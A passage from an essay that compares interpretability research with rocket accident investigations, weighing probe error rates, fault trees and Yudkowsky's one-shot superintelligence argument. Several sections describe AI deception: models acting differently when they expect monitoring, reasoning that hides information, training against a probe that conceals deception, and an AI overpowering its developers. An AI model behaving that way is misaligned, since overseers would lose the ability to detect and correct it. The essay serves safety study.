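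How accurate a tool needs to be depends on what it is used for. One reply to Nanda mentions probes that detected strategic deception with 95% to 99% accuracy. Suppose a probe catches 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million answers, it would flag 99 deceptive ones and 9,999 honest ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. Nanda would be shocked if probes exceeded 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations and on new generations of models.

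An investigator who already knows which answer caused harm has an easier job, because the probe only needs to help choose between a few explanations for that answer. A 1% error rate would be excellent for this purpose. Nanda mainly objects to relying on interpretability to find hidden deception, or to show that a model has none. This is a much weaker objection to the narrower claim that internal measurements can help explain a failure somebody has already noticed.

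Nanda also thinks that interpretability can add safety if its errors differ from those of behavioural tests. For example, suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an interpretability check misses 60%. If their errors are independent, the two together miss only 12%, even though the interpretability check is much weaker on its own. But if every dangerous model that gets past the tests also gets past the interpretability check, the combination still misses 20%.

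### How much anyone needs to understand

Hendrycks and Hiscott object more fundamentally to explaining a model part by part. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation, which is less than a kilobyte and so at least a billion times smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if such a short explanation could capture what a model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. A summary also tends to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

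This is a good argument against expecting a complete explanation, but rocket investigators don't have one either. Instead of following each molecule in a fuel tank, they measure pressure, which summarizes the motion of an enormous number of molecules. Pressure is useful because engineers can use it to predict when a tank will burst. Similarly, someone investigating why a model gave a wrong drug dose doesn't need a short description of everything the model does, only of what made the difference in that conversation.

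Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably accept much of this. They favour representation engineering, which studies patterns across many parts of a model, and they compare it to the way meteorologists study weather without tracing molecules. It is harder to know whether models have quantities as dependable as pressure. Physicists can explain why pressure summarises the molecules so well, but nobody has a comparable theory for a language model's activations.

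Google DeepMind has also become less ambitious about explaining models in full. In March 2025 it gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results, including a test in which they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting users' harmful intentions. That December, Nanda (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving specific safety problems. Most existing techniques worked poorly with large models, complicated environments and long chains of thought, where many important behaviours now occur.

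*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) recommends choosing a task with a measurable result, such as finding a goal planted in a model, and trying the simplest methods first. These include asking the model, reading its reasoning, steering it and using probes. The paper cites Anthropic's work on whether a model recognised when it was being tested, in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

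Critics of this approach worry that researchers will stop trying to understand models. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers always judge interpretability against behavioural methods that take fewer resources, the work that scores well will survive, and it may not be the work that explains the most. A reply to DeepMind's post adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how people would use their theories. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* compares AI engineers who work without theories of how AI models work to structural engineers without models of the wind.

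The history of rocket investigations supports the critics on this point. Japan's engineers could trace the LE-7 pump failure to a tiny cutting mark because they knew how fatigue cracks grow. Engineers had begun studying metal fatigue in the nineteenth century, partly to find out why railway axles broke. But a company releasing a model this year can't wait for a theory that good, so its own researchers can reasonably use the methods that already work.

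### A fault tree with no drawing

A rocket investigator can draw a fault tree because someone designed the rocket. Columbia's investigators used engineering drawings to work out which sensor cables ran behind which panel. AI developers know a model's general layout, including how many layers it has, but they have no equivalent drawing showing which parts handle drug doses or flattery.

Some AI systems have had such a drawing. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could have explained what each number in it meant. Those engineers assigned the meanings themselves, whereas researchers have to look for meanings in a language model after training. Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain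 a billion or more concepts.

Without a drawing, developers can't rely as much on ruling things out. Suppose rocket investigators list five possible causes of a failure, each with a probability of 19%, and leave 5% for something they haven't thought of. If they rule out four, the fifth has a probability of:

19 ÷ (19 + 5) ≈ 79%

Now suppose AI investigators also list five causes, but understand the model so poorly that they give each 10% and leave 50% for something not on the list. After they rule out four, the fifth has a probability of only:

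10 ÷ (10 + 50) ≈ 17%

AI investigators can make up for the missing drawing by testing the remaining suspected cause directly. If the fault disappears when they switch off a feature and returns when they switch it back on, they have good evidence that the feature causes the fault, even without having listed every alternative. The missing drawing therefore mostly affects how they explain a known failure, rather than whether they can.

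An incomplete explanation is a much bigger problem for showing that a model has no dangerous fault than for diagnosing a known one, because there may be no symptom to switch on and off. One participant argued to Nanda that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out any fault in the rest. Nanda answered that the 99.9% might consist of a huge number of small rules that each made sense alone but not necessarily in combination. Another participant had seen no explanation that covered more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain.

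### Measuring a model can change it

Measuring a rocket can affect it slightly, since sensors need openings and cables. But a rocket has no information about what engineers hope to find, and its faults don't adapt to avoid detection.

Reading a model's activations afterwards is even less intrusive than using a sensor, because a replay can't change what the model did in the original conversation. But a model could behave differently because it expects to be monitored, whether or not anyone is monitoring it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that models know things like "Someone's probably monitoring my chain of thought."

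An AI model's written reasoning may be hard to interpret even when people can read it. The AI researcher David Bau told Persuasion, an online magazine, that a model could use words that look like English to carry some other information. Written reasoning can therefore have a calibration problem, as rocket telemetry can, but ordinary readers may not notice because the text seems to need no translation.

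The more serious danger is that developers will use a measurement to train the model, as Google did by accident in the small experiment where the penalty also affected the model's written reasoning. Suppose a company keeps adjusting a deceptive model until a probe stops detecting deception. If each adjustment has a 10% chance of removing the deception and a 1% chance of hiding it from the probe, there is a 1 in 11 chance that the model is still deceptive when the company stops. If the company trains the model directly against the probe, the chance of hiding the deception might rise to 10% per adjustment, and the chance that the model is still deceptive would then be 1 in 2.

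Amodei recommends treating interpretability like an exam whose questions the student never sees in advance. He says developers should be very reluctant to train a commercial model on interpretability results. They should also avoid checking the results too often while adjusting the training, because each check leaks a little information about the exam into the model.

This advice limits how much developers can learn from internal measurements. Rocket engineers can use the same pressure sensor after every repair without making it less trustworthy, whereas AI developers may need to keep some tools in reserve and must decide when a failure is serious enough to use one. This difference weakens the comparison most for very capable models, but it isn't a reason to prefer behavioural tests, since developers can train a model to pass those too.

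### Failures that leave nobody to investigate

Engineers survived every rocket failure described so far, so they could investigate it and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the first failure of a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any person at almost everything, could kill everyone, in which case nobody would be left to study a record of its activations.

In *Book Review*, Mowshowitz says the book under review compares the problem to launching a space probe, and quotes its claim that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test." Engineers can experiment before the launch, but they can't bring the probe back to correct a mistake.

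Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA lander that worked on Mars for six years. Its designers had made it possible to repair the software by radio. In November 1982, controllers sent an update meant to protect the ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction. Engineers could not use their knowledge of the cause to recover Viking 1, though it could help them on later missions.

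One reply to Yudkowsky is that the Viking mistake happened on Earth, so more careful checking could have prevented it. This is a fair objection to treating the loss as unavoidable, but it also supports the idea that checking has to come first when a repair system can disable itself.

Yudkowsky's other spacecraft example is Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes during the 11-month flight, and exploded as the spacecraft prepared to fire its engine. A brief test in a vacuum chamber would not have reproduced those 11 months. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers face a larger gap between test conditions and real use, because they can safely test only AI that is too weak to overpower them. An AI that behaves well in those tests might not do so once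 it is able to overpower its developers.

In the earlier example of a rocket with five hidden faults, engineers could repair one fault after each loss. If the first loss ended the programme instead, they would have to cut each fault's risk from 20% to about 0.2% before the first launch for a 99% chance of success.

Many researchers expect developers to get much of the necessary experience from failures of weaker AI, and replies to Yudkowsky quote several of them. Paul Christiano expects developers to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks has argued that models may start deceiving people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to respond. Joe Carlsmith suggests that developers might catch an AI attempting to take over and learn from the attempt.

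Yudkowsky doesn't deny that developers can learn from weaker models, but he doubts that they will learn enough. Whether they do depends on how well lessons from weak models apply to strong ones, and we can't learn that from spacecraft. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. The Viking and Mars Observer cases show that a single-attempt project can fail despite careful preparation, but they are not evidence of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

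Most AI failures so far have left people able to respond. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o within about a day, and could have done so without examining the model's activations. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post argues that failures would remain survivable if faulty models mostly cheated on tasks or behaved erratically, and that the real danger comes from models that deliberately seek power. The comparison with rockets works reasonably well for survivable failures.

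For critical failures, developers would need to use internal measurements before the failure, more like an inspection than an accident investigation. Another participant hopes that interpretability could turn a critical failure into an ordinary one by catching the problem early. NASA could have caught Mars Polar Lander's software fault this way, on the ground before launch. But an inspection of a superintelligence would have to find a fault that nobody had yet seen, in a system that might be able to hide it. Nanda thinks interpretability is least likely to be reliable for that task.
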